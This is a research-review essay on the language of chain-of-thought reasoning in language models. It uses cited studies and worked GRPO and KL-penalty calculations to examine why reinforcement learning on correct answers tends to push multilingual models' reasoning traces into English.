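Forcing a model to reason in the question's language doesn't always lower accuracy, even without extra training. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares a plain instruction to think in that language, which models often ignored, with a forced opening in the language. On multiple-choice exam questions in Bengali, the forced opening raised the share of Bengali in the traces of DeepSeek's 70-billion-parameter Llama model from 1% to 91%, and accuracy rose from 51% to 62%. In Yoruba, the model's accuracy fell from 40% to 36%.

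Forced results are still relevant to reinforcement learning despite this objection. Training starts from the model as it is, and a model that repeats itself endlessly in Telugu will earn little reward in Telugu, whatever the cause. But during training the checker scores traces that the model started itself, not ones that a researcher started for it. The model might leave English only on problems where it can reason well enough in the other language, and forced experiments can't measure the accuracy gap on traces it starts itself.

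### What is left after equal training

A fairer comparison gives the model equal practice in both languages. In *Rethinking the Multilingual Reasoning Gap with Layer Swap*, Lasbordes, Chatelain and Seddah (2026) trained two versions of Qwen3-8B-Base for each of five languages. For French, for example, both versions learned from the same kinds of French questions and answers and from about 10 billion tokens of text, but one saw reasoning traces in French and the other saw them in English. After training, neither version had to be forced to reason in its assigned language.

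On average across five tests, the version that reasoned in English outscored the version that reasoned in the other language by 1.9 points for Spanish, 2.7 for French, 3.1 for German and Chinese, and 3.5 for Swahili. On AIME the gap was 5 to 7 points for the first four languages and 12 for Swahili. On programming problems the two versions scored about the same. On grade-school maths in Swahili, reasoning in Swahili scored higher than reasoning in English, 93.2% to 89.7%. The reasoning traces in the other languages were machine translations, which probably lowered those versions' scores, so Lasbordes and colleagues regard their estimates of the gap as upper bounds.

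Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues (2026), in *GRPO Beyond English*, got a similar result with reinforcement learning. They rewarded nine small models for correct answers and added a bonus for reasoning either in English or in the question's language. Averaged over their tests, accuracy was 1.3 to 4.1 points higher with English reasoning, depending on the model. The gap was larger for Bengali, Telugu and Swahili than for French, German, Chinese or Japanese. They tried the bonus for the question's language only where at least 2.5% of a model's initial traces used that language, so the averages leave out the models for which this training would have been hardest.

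These two studies are the best evidence that lack of practice doesn't explain the whole accuracy gap between languages. They also suggest that the remaining gap is usually a few points, while forcing a model to reason in another language can produce a gap of 30 or 40. The larger gaps on AIME deserve more weight than the averages, because reinforcement learning on reasoning relies heavily on hard maths problems with checkable answers.

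For other tasks, the language of reasoning may affect scores too little for reinforcement learning to favor one language. Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models*, asked four models open-ended questions in English and forced them to think in 15 languages. Another model rated Qwen3-8B's answers 96.8 out of 100 on average after thinking in English and 95.8 after thinking in the other languages. In *MET* (2026), a study of moral reasoning, prompting a model to reason in the user's language lowered its score by 2.17 points, but adding training to reason that way raised it by 2.02.

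Reasoning in another language may not beat reasoning in English even on a task that seems to favour that language. *Investigating the Role of Reasoning-Language Alignment in Monolingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) tested models on answering German questions from German documents. Models that reasoned in English sometimes got details wrong, and one dropped the umlaut from a river's name. Matching the language of the reasoning to that of the documents reduced the accuracy lost by forcing German, but forced German still didn't beat the English that the models used by default.

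### Where the advantage comes from

Far more training data is available in English than in other languages. Mofakhami, Sahu and colleagues (2026) note in *Building Multilingual Bridges* that most open datasets of reasoning traces are entirely in English, and that many developers don't disclose the languages in theirs. If this imbalance explains the accuracy gap, more training in other languages should narrow the gap.

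Barua and colleagues tested the effect of pretraining by training three base models on the same 20,000 English traces. Qwen2.5-7B had learned from text in 29 languages. Qwen2.5-Math-7B had the same pretraining plus over a trillion tokens of mathematical text, mainly in English and Chinese. Qwen3-8B-Base had learned from twice as much text as Qwen2.5-7B, in 119 languages. The table shows their average scores on MATH-500 questions in the nine languages.

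| Base model | Reasoning in English | Reasoning in the question's language |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 80.4% | 32.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 81.4% | 12.6% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 90.4% | 62.0% |

Broader pretraining cut the gap from 48 points to 28, though Qwen3-8B-Base also had more data of every kind. The maths model's Chinese reasoning got 36 points worse even though its extra pretraining included Chinese, and the model also had trouble staying in several of the languages. The amount of text in a language therefore doesn't fully predict how well a model will reason in it.

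The results from Tam and colleagues also suggest that the differences in accuracy come from training rather than from the languages themselves. Reasoning in Spanish lowered one model's score by 33 points but didn't lower another's. If English were inherently better than Spanish for mathematics, every capable model should do worse in Spanish. Chinese did almost as well as English in the three models built on Alibaba's Qwen, whose developers use a lot of Chinese text in training.

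Equal amounts of fine-tuning don't remove the advantage English has from pretraining. Lasbordes and colleagues trained a model to reason in Swahili using 10 billion tokens of Swahili material, but it still scored 72.4% on English questions and only 67.0% on the same questions in Swahili. They also copied ten middle layers from a model trained entirely in English into their French-reasoning model. It continued to reason in French, and its average score rose from 72.4% to 74.7%, close to the 75.0% of the version that reasoned in English. Layers from their German or Chinese models gave no such improvement.

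Lasbordes and colleagues suggest that reasoning training works better in English because the middle layers already favor English. But the English model learned from original traces, while the German and Chinese models learned from translations, so its middle layers may instead be better because its examples were cleaner. Either way, the advantage would come from the training data.

### Tokens per problem

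English could have an advantage that doesn't depend on how much mathematics the model has read in it. The easiest candidate to measure is the number of tokens the reasoning takes. A model has a limited number of tokens for each attempt and gets no reward if it runs out before answering. It would therefore get more reward when reasoning in a language that needs fewer tokens, even if each step were equally reliable in every language.

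Reasoning in some languages takes far more tokens than reasoning in English. On AIME, the 32-billion-parameter model tested by Barua and colleagues used about 11,300 tokens on average when it reasoned in English about questions in other languages. It used 15,700 when it reasoned in Chinese, 19,000 in Japanese and 31,100 in Telugu, just under the limit of 32,768. French traces took only 7,700 tokens but were still less accurate than English ones.

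Much of the accuracy gap between languages comes from the way models split text. In the models that Barua and colleagues trained on English traces, languages that used more tokens tended to have lower accuracy, with a correlation of −0.82. When they measured length in bytes instead, the correlation was only −0.16. Developers usually build a model's vocabulary from a sample of text, so common English words get their own tokens while Telugu words break into pieces. This advantage for English is separate from mathematical skill, but it also reflects how much English was in the data.

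In *EfficientXLang*, Ahuja, Vaddamanu and Patra (2025) gave models maths problems in English and asked them to reason in seven other languages. The full DeepSeek R1 used fewer tokens on average in all seven than in English, from 8% fewer in Hindi to 44% fewer in Korean. The traces remained shorter after translation into English, so compact vocabulary can't be the whole reason. Accuracy was the same as in English on MATH-500, but about 12.5% lower on average on the 2025 AIME problems.

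The scoring behind those accuracy figures was lenient, because a problem counted as solved if one of four attempts succeeded in the right language. Some of the shorter traces may also have left out useful checking. Still, the results make it hard to argue that models use English because it takes the fewest tokens. In programming, *Chinese Language Is Not More Efficient Than English in Vibe Coding* (2026) found that which language used fewer tokens depended on the model. GLM-5, a Chinese model, used 2% fewer tokens in Chinese.

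Tam and colleagues suggest that each language may also activate its own problem-solving habits. They found that Chinese traces more often divided problems into smaller goals (a correlation of 0.51), while English traces more often worked backwards from a possible answer (0.30). The models could have learned these habits from their training texts in each language. The correlations don't show that the English habits work better.

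### An advantage made by imitation

Nobody has yet shown that English helps for reasons unrelated to training data. Mofakhami and colleagues call it an open question whether English, or any single language, is best for reasoning. Settling this would require a model trained, from pretraining onwards, on equally good and equally plentiful text in two languages. The existing comparisons equalise only the training after pretraining, so the remaining gap of a few points could easily come from differences in the pretraining data.

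If data explains the accuracy gap, then imitation during pretraining produced the advantage that reinforcement learning selects for. A supporter of the imitation account could fairly say that reinforcement learning created no new advantage for English.

Even if English's accuracy advantage came from pretraining, reasoning in English would not have to be a mere habit. A habit would survive if another language became just as accurate, whereas a preference that depends on accuracy would weaken as the gap closed and could reverse if another language moved ahead. The source of the advantage therefore doesn't show which account is right. The accounts differ on whether the reward is strong enough to keep a model reasoning in English, or to bring it back to English when it starts out in another language.

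## How a reward for correct answers can change the reasoning language

If a model answers more accurately when it reasons in English, rewarding only correct answers could shift it towards English. Simple arithmetic shows how large that shift could be, and why two reasonable calculations that start from the same model give final shares of English near 100% and near 7%.

### One group of sixteen attempts

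DeepSeek trained R1-Zero and R1 with GRPO, which has the model attempt each question several times and compares the attempts with each other. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives the score of attempt *i*, called its advantage, as

*Aᵢ* = (*rᵢ* − group mean) / group standard deviation,

where *rᵢ* is the attempt's reward. Training makes the tokens of an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

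Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a Ukrainian maths question, the group size DeepSeek used. It reasons in English twice, getting both right, and in Ukrainian 14 times, getting four right. The six correct attempts earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, so the mean is 0.375 and the standard deviation is √(0.375 × 0.625), or about 0.484. Each correct attempt scores (1 − 0.375)/0.484, about +1.29, and each wrong one scores about −0.77. The English attempts therefore average +1.29, while the Ukrainian ones average (4 × 1.29 − 10 × 0.77)/14, or about −0.18.

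Every token in an attempt is assigned the same advantage, including the opening words that set the language. The update therefore makes English openings more likely and Ukrainian ones less likely, even though language is not part of the calculation.

A correct answer counts for more when few attempts are correct. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) shows that if a fraction *s* of the attempts are correct, each correct one scores √((1 − *s*)/*s*) and each wrong one −√(*s*/(1 − *s*)). If only one attempt in 16 had been right, it would have scored +3.87. So if the model solved a problem once in English and never in Ukrainian, that one success would have about three times the effect that an English success had in the example.

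Luck strongly affects the result in a single group, since two English attempts could easily both have failed. Over thousands of groups, the luck averages out and the effect of the accuracy gap remains.

### How quickly English spreads

To find the average effect, treat the language as a single choice. Let *p* be the share of traces in English, *a*ₑ the accuracy of English traces and *a*ₜ the accuracy of traces in the question's language. The expected reward is

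*J* = *p a*ₑ + (1 − *p*) *a*ₜ.

Training adjusts the log-odds of English, *z* = log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and a small change in *z* changes *p* by *p*(1 − *p*) times as much. If both accuracies stay fixed, the gradient is

d*J*/d*z* = *p*(1 − *p*)(*a*ₑ − *a*ₜ).

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives an update of the same form for GRPO. Dividing by the standard deviation changes the update's speed but not its direction.

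If accuracy is 0.7 in English and 0.5 in Ukrainian, the gradient is 0.0002 when English makes up 0.1% of traces, 0.0095 at 5% and 0.05 at 50%. The shift toward English is slow while English is rare, speeds up, and slows again once nearly every trace is in English. At a constant learning rate, going from 0.1% to 50% would take about 40 times as long as going from 5% to 50%. If the two accuracies are equal, the gradient is zero.

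With three languages, a second-best one can get ahead for a while. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, show that the relative odds of two options change at the rate

d/d*t* log(*Pᵢ*/*Pⱼ*) = *PᵢDᵢ* − *PⱼDⱼ*,

where *P* is an option's current probability and *D* is its reward minus the model's average reward. Imagine a model that reasons in Ukrainian 70% of the time, Chinese 25% and English 5%, with accuracies of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. Its average is 0.535. For Chinese, *PD* is 0.25 × 0.065, or about 0.016. For English it is 0.05 × 0.165, or about 0.008. Chinese would therefore gain on English at first, even though English is more accurate.

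Chen, Li and Zou (2025) prove in *On the Mechanism of Reasoning Pattern Selection in Reinforcement Learning* that training in this kind of model eventually settles on the most accurate option. But if that option starts out rare and the second-best option is more accurate than the model's average, the time needed may grow faster than exponentially with the best option's rarity. A training run that stops after a few thousand steps could therefore leave a model reasoning in its second-best language.

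### Languages the model rarely tries

The gradient formula assumes that the model tries both languages. If English makes up 0.1% of traces, the chance that a group of 16 contains any English is 1 − 0.999¹⁶, or about 1.6%. In the other 98.4% of groups, every trace is in Ukrainian, so GRPO can't compare the two languages. Even when a group includes an English trace, it gives no signal if all 16 answers are right or all are wrong.

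A long training run partly makes up for a reasoning style's rarity. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step and 16 attempts at each question, or about 5.3 million attempts in total. A style used in 0.1% of attempts would appear more than 5,000 times, but one used in one of every 100 million would probably never appear. In Rad and colleagues' mathematical model, an option that starts with a probability of exactly zero stays at zero.

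Mroueh saw something similar with accuracy when training a small Qwen model on grade-school maths. Average success rose from 21% to 37.5%, but the model barely improved on questions it never got right at the start. In *ExpRL*, Xiang, Setlur and colleagues (2026) describe this as the main obstacle to training on hard problems. They chose maths problems that a model had failed in all 64 attempts, and had a second copy of the model compare the first copy's attempts with a reference solution and award partial credit. This prepared the model better for later training that rewarded only correct answers than using that kind of reward from the start.

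Chen and colleagues show that supervised fine-tuning can make a rare but accurate pattern more common, after which the model adopts it quickly during reinforcement learning. Example traces can do the same for a language. A few hundred English traces before reinforcement learning could therefore determine whether the model uses English often enough for reinforcement learning to favor it if it is more accurate.

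The same limit makes an existing habit of reasoning in English harder to change, because when only 1% of traces are in Ukrainian, only about 15% of groups contain one. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* suggests that R1-Zero's language mixing may have come from its pretraining text, which was mostly Chinese and English.

### When neither language starts out more accurate

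A zero gradient doesn't guarantee that the balance between two equally accurate languages will last. Suppose a model reasons in English 70% of the time and in Ukrainian 30%, and gets half its answers right in each. Correct English attempts make up 35% of all attempts, and correct Ukrainian ones 15%. Both earn 0.5 more than the average. By the formula of Sinha and colleagues, the odds of a correct English attempt over a correct Ukrainian one therefore rise at a rate of 0.35 × 0.5 − 0.15 × 0.5, or 0.1.

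At first the overall share of English stays at 70%, because wrong English attempts decrease as fast as correct ones increase. But accuracy rises more than twice as fast in English as in Ukrainian, since the model gets more practice in English. The resulting accuracy gap then increases the share of traces in English. Rad and colleagues similarly conclude that among equally correct ways of solving a problem, the one that was most common at the start comes to dominate.

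In this way, a habit from pretraining could become a real advantage during reinforcement learning. A model that ends up more accurate in English may have started equally good in both languages and practised English more. The calculation probably exaggerates the effect, because it assumes that nothing learned in English carries over to Ukrainian. In a real model, practising algebra in one language should help in the other.

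### Why a KL penalty can give 7% instead of 100%

Many training runs subtract a KL penalty from the reward. The penalty is β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, which is usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, starts from a standard result for the best possible balance between the two. The ideal probability of an attempt *y* is

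π(*y*) = ref(*y*) exp(*r*(*y*)/β) / *Z*,

where ref(*y*) is its probability under the reference model and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. Every correct attempt gets the same boost, exp(1/β), whatever its language. Wrong attempts get none.

As β falls towards zero, the boost becomes so large that wrong attempts disappear. What remains is the reference model with its wrong attempts filtered out, and the correct ones keep their original odds relative to each other. The odds of English therefore rise only by the factor *a*ₑ/*a*ₜ. If the model starts with 5% English and has accuracies of 0.7 and 0.5, English ends up with

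(0.05 × 0.7) / (0.05 × 0.7 + 0.95 × 0.5) ≈ 6.9%.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards doesn't change this limit. In Mroueh's analysis with a fixed reference model, each round still multiplies the probability of every correct attempt at a question by the same factor.

Chen and colleagues use the same kind of penalty but assume that accuracy within each way of reasoning never changes. The odds of English then rise by a factor of exp((*a*ₑ − *a*ₜ)/β), which grows without limit as β shrinks. The table compares the two calculations for the same starting model.

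| β | English share if accuracy in each language is fixed | English share if accuracy in each language can improve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0% | 5.9% |
| 0.1 | 28% | 6.9% |
| 0.01 | Over 99.9% | 6.9% |

In the right-hand column, the model learns to answer correctly every time in Ukrainian too, and once it does, the reward no longer favors switching to English. In the middle column, the model can become more accurate only by using English more often. DeepSeek set β at 0.001 for R1-Zero, which is small enough that the two assumptions give very different results.

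Chen and colleagues found some evidence that accuracies can stay fixed during reinforcement learning. They sorted models' solutions to number puzzles, long sums and harder maths problems into patterns, then measured how often the models used each pattern and how often it worked, before and after training. After training, the models used the more successful patterns more often, while the success rate within a pattern sometimes hardly changed. The researchers suggest that choosing a different pattern is easier to learn than carrying out the same one better.

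The choice of language is probably a clear example of this. A few opening words can switch a trace into English, whereas doing algebra reliably in Ukrainian takes thousands of correct tokens. But accuracy in a language can also improve, and training on translated traces produces large gains. Real training should therefore fall between the two columns, and closer to the middle one if the choice of language changes faster than skill does.

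Dymetman also doubts that real models reach the filtered distribution, because a network may be unable to represent it. In a toy example, a model writes sequences of three symbols, choosing each using only the previous one, and gets a reward when the first and last match. When 1/β was 10, the trained model wrote a single one of the nine correct sequences 97% of the time, although the same model could have come much closer to the filtered distribution. Weakening the penalty pushed it towards the answers it could produce most reliably. If language models behave similarly, a small β could make them settle on one language well before theory predicts.

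### Replacing the reference model

The 6.9% figure also depends on measuring the penalty from the same reference model throughout training. DeepSeek instead replaced the reference with the latest version of the model every 400 steps. According to the supplement to the R1 paper, the model may need to move far from its starting point over thousands of steps, and updating the reference let it explore while keeping training stable.

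On a single question, replacing the reference has the same effect as weakening the penalty. Two rounds at a given β multiply the weight of correct attempts by exp(1/β) twice, which is equivalent to one round at half that β. The limit for English is still 6.9%, because English has no advantage left once every Ukrainian attempt at the question is correct.

But training moves on to new questions. Suppose the model keeps its increased preference for English but still has accuracies of 0.7 and 0.5 on them. Each stretch of training then multiplies the odds of English by up to 1.4. At that maximum rate, ten stretches would raise its share from 5% to 60%. R1-Zero's run had 26 stretches of 400 steps, which would raise it to 99.7%.

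This example is too pessimistic because it assumes that skill in Ukrainian doesn't improve from one set of problems to the next. But it does show that a KL penalty with a moving reference limits how fast the language can change without determining the final language. To tell whether a penalty preserved the original language, researchers need to know both the value of β and whether the reference moved.

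### A controlled test with solution formats

Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, tested the competition between habit and reward directly, using formats for maths solutions instead of languages. They trained their own models from scratch, so they knew exactly what each had read. All the main mixtures contained general mathematical text and code, plus different amounts of three sets of solved problems:

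- TinyGSM has 12.3 million problems with solutions written as short Python functions.
- OpenMathInstruct1 has 1.8 million problems with solutions in a different code format.
- OpenMathInstruct2 has 14 million problems with solutions in ordinary English.

Each set has recognisable markers, so the researchers could count how often a model used each format. They then trained the models with reinforcement learning on grade-school maths, rewarding only correct answers. Most runs used PPO, the older algorithm that GRPO simplifies.

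A 150-million-parameter model trained on all three datasets soon produced almost only TinyGSM-style code. It switched during its first pass through the training questions, at the same time as its biggest gain in accuracy. When the researchers raised the coefficient of the KL penalty from 0.001 to 0.01, the model still produced some solutions in ordinary English, and its final accuracy was about the same. For two simpler mixtures, removing the penalty made little difference compared with a coefficient of 0.001.

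The most informative comparison involved only TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1. With four copies of OpenMathInstruct1 in the pretraining text, a small model initially used that dataset's format for 62% of its solutions and TinyGSM's for 28%. Reinforcement learning overrode this habit, and the model ended up using TinyGSM's format almost exclusively.

With eight copies, the model began with a similar split between formats, and TinyGSM solutions were again more accurate than the others. But reinforcement learning settled on OpenMathInstruct1. Overall accuracy fell, and the model finished less accurate than the one trained on four copies. Zhao and colleagues call this a failure of reinforcement learning, and in most of their runs the more accurate format won. Still, the result shows that pretraining can lead a model to adopt a worse way of reasoning even when it is rewarded for correct answers.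 Since the starting split was similar in both cases, the extra copies must have changed something else, perhaps how easily the model could become more consistent in the OpenMathInstruct1 format.

Larger models shifted to a different format. One with a billion parameters, trained on all three sets, moved to solutions in ordinary English, although this was its least common format at the start and TinyGSM's was more accurate. The researchers attribute this to the larger model's greater ability to solve problems in words. The outcome seems to have depended on how accurate the model could become with practice, which the calculation with fixed accuracies leaves out.

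GRPO also settled on one format, but less smoothly. In one run the model was moving towards ordinary English, then switched to TinyGSM as accuracy temporarily collapsed. A third method, expert iteration, hardly changed the mix of formats. In each round the researchers collected the model's correct solutions and used them to fine-tune the original base model. The first round is close to the filtering calculation that gives 6.9% for English, so it should produce only a small shift. Zhao and colleagues suspect that returning to the same base model each time slowed the change.

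Formats are an imperfect stand-in for languages. A computer ran the Python solutions, so models using code didn't have to do the arithmetic themselves, and no human language offers that help. The models were also tiny by current standards and wrote short solutions. Zhao and colleagues leave multilingual pretraining as an open question. Still, the study shows that reinforcement learning doesn't always keep the most common style, nor does it always find the most accurate one.

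### Strategies the base model doesn't have

Researchers have since disagreed about how far reinforcement learning can take a model beyond what it learned in pretraining. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) groups the Echo Chamber results with evidence from repeated sampling. Models trained by reinforcement learning beat their base models when each gets a few attempts at a problem, but the base models often catch up when each gets many. This suggests that reinforcement learning mostly makes models more reliable at producing solutions they could already find. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) used chess to study how pretraining affects the results of reinforcement learning. Models that predicted their pretraining data better also played better after reinforcement learning, though the reward sometimes strengthened wrong moves.

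*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that applying reinforcement learning directly to base models widened the range of problems they could solve when given many attempts. It attributes the usual narrowing largely to earlier supervised fine-tuning. The Echo Chamber models narrowed to one format without a separate fine-tuning stage, but their pretraining data included millions of solved problems in fixed formats, which may have had the same effect. Both studies found that the mix of pretraining data strongly influences what reinforcement learning can do.

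*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) reports evidence that reinforcement learning can do more than choose among complete strategies. Its models learned to solve problems by repeated simplification. During reinforcement learning, some began to combine several steps into one or carry them out in parallel, but they did so reliably only if pretraining had taught them to chain simple steps together. A control model whose pretraining included simplification steps about as often, but without the chaining, didn't develop the new strategies to the same extent.

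If reasoning languages work in a similar way, reinforcement learning might do more than choose between English and Ukrainian. It might combine pieces the model had learned separately into a style that the base model never used as a whole, such as switching languages partway through a calculation.

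## Experiments in which reinforcement learning pushes reasoning into English

If reasoning in English produces more correct answers and a model does it often enough, rewarding correct answers should move the model's traces into English. *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) tests this prediction most directly. The researchers trained models on maths questions in five languages other than English, rewarded only correct answers, and tracked the language of the traces during training. In seven of the 15 main runs, accuracy rose as the traces moved almost entirely into English, a shift the researchers call cross-lingual collapse.

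### Fifteen runs on translated maths problems

The training questions came from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, which GPT-4o translated into Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Thai and Ukrainian. The researchers redid translations that fell below a quality threshold and checked that every number was preserved. They then used GRPO to train three small instruction-tuned models on each language separately: OLMo-2 (1 billion parameters), Llama-3.2 (3 billion) and Qwen-2.5 (1.5 billion).

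To measure the language of a trace, the researchers removed the formulas, then counted Cyrillic words as Ukrainian and words in Latin letters as English. This method is crude, since it doesn't distinguish Ukrainian from Russian and counts some abbreviations as English, but it is good enough to detect a large shift.

When Llama trained on Ukrainian questions, the share of Ukrainian words fell by 82.6 points to 0.3%, and the share of English words rose from 16% to 96.8%. Accuracy on Ukrainian test questions rose by 17.1 points to 70.9%. Most of the change in language and accuracy happened between steps 100 and 250. In one example, the model reasoned in Ukrainian at step 100 and got the answer wrong, then reasoned in English at step 200 and got it right.

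The table shows the share of words in the question's language after training, with the accuracy gain in brackets, in percentage points. Before training, the share was at least 75% in every case.

| Language of the questions | OLMo-2 | Llama-3.2 | Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 0.3% (+34.3) | 94.1% (+7.4) | 92.9% (+1.3) |
| Japanese | 2.3% (+45.4) | 96.4% (+6.6) | 95.8% (+7.5) |
| Korean | 14.3% (+39.9) | 82.4% (+14.5) | 94.3% (+3.5) |
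| Thai | 1.4% (+27.2) | 84.1% (+16.3) | 8.3% (+31.7) |
| Ukrainian | 0.3% (+37.8) | 0.3% (+17.1) | 99.3% (+4.9) |

The seven runs that collapsed also had the seven largest gains in accuracy. Five of them were OLMo-2 runs, which weakens this evidence because OLMo-2 had the most room to improve. It initially answered only 2.5% of Thai questions and 25.5% of Chinese ones correctly.

A larger OLMo-2 model, with 7 billion parameters, gives better evidence that the gains came from switching to English. After training on Chinese questions, it wrote almost no Chinese, and its accuracy on them had risen from 50% to 83%. On English versions of the same problems, its accuracy rose only from 82% to 90%. The share of problems it solved in English but not in Chinese fell from 36% to 10%. Most of the improvement on the Chinese questions therefore seems to come from a skill the model already had in English.

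### Why some languages survive

The researchers attribute the differences between languages to how much text exists in each. By their account, models mostly keep reasoning in Chinese and Japanese, which have a lot of text, do so somewhat less in Korean, which has less, and largely stop in Thai and Ukrainian, which have the least. The results fit this explanation only loosely. Llama lost Ukrainian but kept Thai, Qwen did the reverse, and OLMo-2 lost all five languages.

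*When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* also attributes OLMo-2's collapse to pretraining dominated by English, and it classes Llama with Qwen as "non-English dominant". It bases this classification on the developers' reports, which describe multilingual abilities for Llama and Qwen but only English performance for OLMo-2. A model trained mostly on English can still handle many languages, though, and the paper's introduction cites the Llama 3 report as an example of English-dominant pretraining. The Llama runs are therefore poor evidence about the effects of balanced pretraining. They may differ from the OLMo-2 runs simply because Llama was already fairly good in these languages. It answered 54% of Ukrainian questions correctly at the start, compared with 7% for OLMo-2.

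Accuracy alone doesn't explain the Qwen results. Before training, Qwen answered between 35% and 39% of questions correctly in Japanese, Korean, Thai and Ukrainian, and about 74% in English. It seemed to have about as much to gain from reasoning in English in all four languages, yet only the Thai traces collapsed into English. Accuracy then reached 68% on Thai questions but stayed near 40% in the other three languages.

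The published changes imply that, at the start of training, English made up 9.4% of Qwen's words on Thai questions and no more than 1.5% on Japanese, Korean or Ukrainian ones. Llama also started with the most English on questions in the language it later lost, Ukrainian. We would expect this if reinforcement learning can only favour a language that the model already uses.

There are two problems with this explanation. Word counts can't distinguish a few traces entirely in English from many traces with an English heading. The paper also gives two figures for the drop in Llama's share of Ukrainian, 82.6 points in the main results and 97.6 in an appendix. The larger figure would mean Llama started with almost no English. The smaller one fits better with the reported share of English words, because the starting shares of Ukrainian and English then add up to 99%.

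An experiment with less varied attempts supports the same explanation. The researchers repeated the Ukrainian run with Llama, using the same starting model and reward, but either lowered the temperature, which makes likely tokens even more likely, or let the model choose only from its most probable tokens. In all three versions, about 81% of the words stayed Ukrainian, and accuracy reached 64% to 66% instead of 71%. So a modest limit on unlikely tokens was enough to keep the model writing mostly in Ukrainian, a habit the reward would otherwise have changed.

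The paper reports one result for each combination of model and language, with no repeated random seeds and no error bars. Since a collapse can start from a few English attempts that happen to succeed, a second Llama run on Thai might end differently. The OLMo-2 result is much more reliable because it appeared in all five languages, and again in Chinese and Korean with the larger model. Llama-3.1-8B kept more than 90% of its words in Chinese and Korean, so larger models don't always collapse.

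### Harder problems

Qwen kept reasoning in Korean while it trained only on GSM8K. Korean made up 94.3% of its words after 1,000 steps and 94.0% after 2,000. When the researchers added about 7,000 harder problems from the SimpleRL-Zoo collection, Korean's share after 2,000 steps was only 14.5%. With the harder problems, accuracy was 47.5% on Korean GSM8K questions, compared with 43.1% without them, and 46.7% on MATH-500 in Korean, compared with 27.1%.

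The researchers argue that harder problems widen the accuracy gap between English and Korean, so that reasoning in English earns more reward. Other teams did find larger gaps on competition problems, but the researchers did not measure Qwen's accuracy in each language on the added problems. GRPO also gives more weight to rarer successes.

For comparison, they fine-tuned Qwen on Korean translations of worked solutions to the same problems. The model kept writing in Korean, as expected, since every example was in Korean. Adding the harder problems raised its MATH-500 accuracy by 7 points, compared with 20 points under reinforcement learning. Some of that difference may come from the training method rather than the language.

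Even after switching to reasoning in English, Qwen scored 47.5% on Korean GSM8K questions, still far below the 74% it scored on English ones. Misreading the questions could explain much of the remaining difference, as it did in the experiments by Kang and colleagues.

The switch to English also spread to questions unlike those in training. On a Korean test of general knowledge, the model trained on GSM8K alone wrote 71.6% of its words in Korean, and the one trained with harder problems wrote 23.4%. Their accuracy was almost the same, at 31.5% and 33.4%. Reinforcement learning on maths had apparently created a habit of using English, which the model carried over to questions where English helped little. So when a finished model reasons in English on a task where English doesn't help, the habit may have come from reinforcement learning on other tasks.

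### Paying the model to stay in Ukrainian

If English spreads because it earns more reward, a large enough bonus for Ukrainian should stop it. The researchers tried this with Llama by adding a language-consistency reward, similar to one that DeepSeek had used:

*R* = correctness + 0.5 × (share of words in Ukrainian).

A correct answer receives 1 point, and a Ukrainian trace adds 0.5 whether or not the answer is correct. English traces therefore receive a higher average reward only if their accuracy is more than 50 percentage points higher. Before training, Llama's accuracy was about 80% on English questions and 54% on Ukrainian ones, so the bonus easily outweighed the difference.

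With the bonus, the model kept 81.6% of its words in Ukrainian, but it improved only about half as much, reaching an accuracy of 62.5% compared with 70.9% without the bonus. A fixed bonus for traces that were at least half Ukrainian gave an accuracy of 62.1%. Discarding mostly English attempts and having the model try again gave 63.8%.

In these runs, the model started its own traces and had practice in Ukrainian, which helps with a problem that language forcing can't solve. Being able to switch to English raised this model's score by 7 to 9 points. Dobler and colleagues found a smaller average advantage for English, but they left out the models that rarely used the question's language to begin with.

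When trained on Ukrainian and Korean questions together, Llama still stopped writing in Ukrainian. When it was trained on Ukrainian, Korean, Chinese and English questions, 79.6% of its words on Ukrainian questions stayed Ukrainian, and accuracy was 63.5%. The optimisation account doesn't obviously predict this result, because the reward was for correct answers alone. Llama may have seen too few Ukrainian questions to switch to English, but the researchers did not test that.

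### Starting from a weaker English habit

The imitation account can still explain the collapses. The models had probably learned most of their mathematics in English, and instruction tuning had then taught them to answer in the user's language. Reinforcement learning did not reward this, so the models may have gone back to their older habit of working in English. A better test is to weaken the English habit first, then see whether training for correct answers brings it back.

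*ExpLang* trained Qwen3-4B, which originally wrote all its reasoning traces in English, to reason in other languages too. The researchers had a larger Qwen3 model write about 500 correct traces in each of 12 other languages. They fine-tuned the smaller model on 7,301 traces, each labelled with its language, and then began reinforcement learning. For the first quarter of the training steps, they gave the model a small bonus for using rare languages. By the end of that stage, it chose English no more often than other languages. After they removed the bonus, English became dominant again.

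In the later stage, the researchers added a bonus to the reward for correctness. Whenever an attempt was correct, every other attempt in the same group and language received an extra 0.5, even if its own answer was wrong. This favours languages the model uses often as well as those in which it is accurate. Suppose the model is 50% accurate in every language. If four attempts in a group are in English, each has an 87.5% chance that at least one of the other three is correct, while a lone attempt in Thai can't earn the bonus. A small lead for English could therefore grow quickly. The researchers also trained a version with the ordinary GRPO reward in this stage. It was about as accurate, but they do not report which languages it used.

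All the questions in this experiment were in English, so a habit of reasoning in the question's language would also have favoured English. Shorter traces can't explain why English returned, because on MATH-500 the original model used about 2,900 tokens when it reasoned in English and 2,340 when forced into the other languages. It was more accurate in English, at 79.4% compared with 75.7%.

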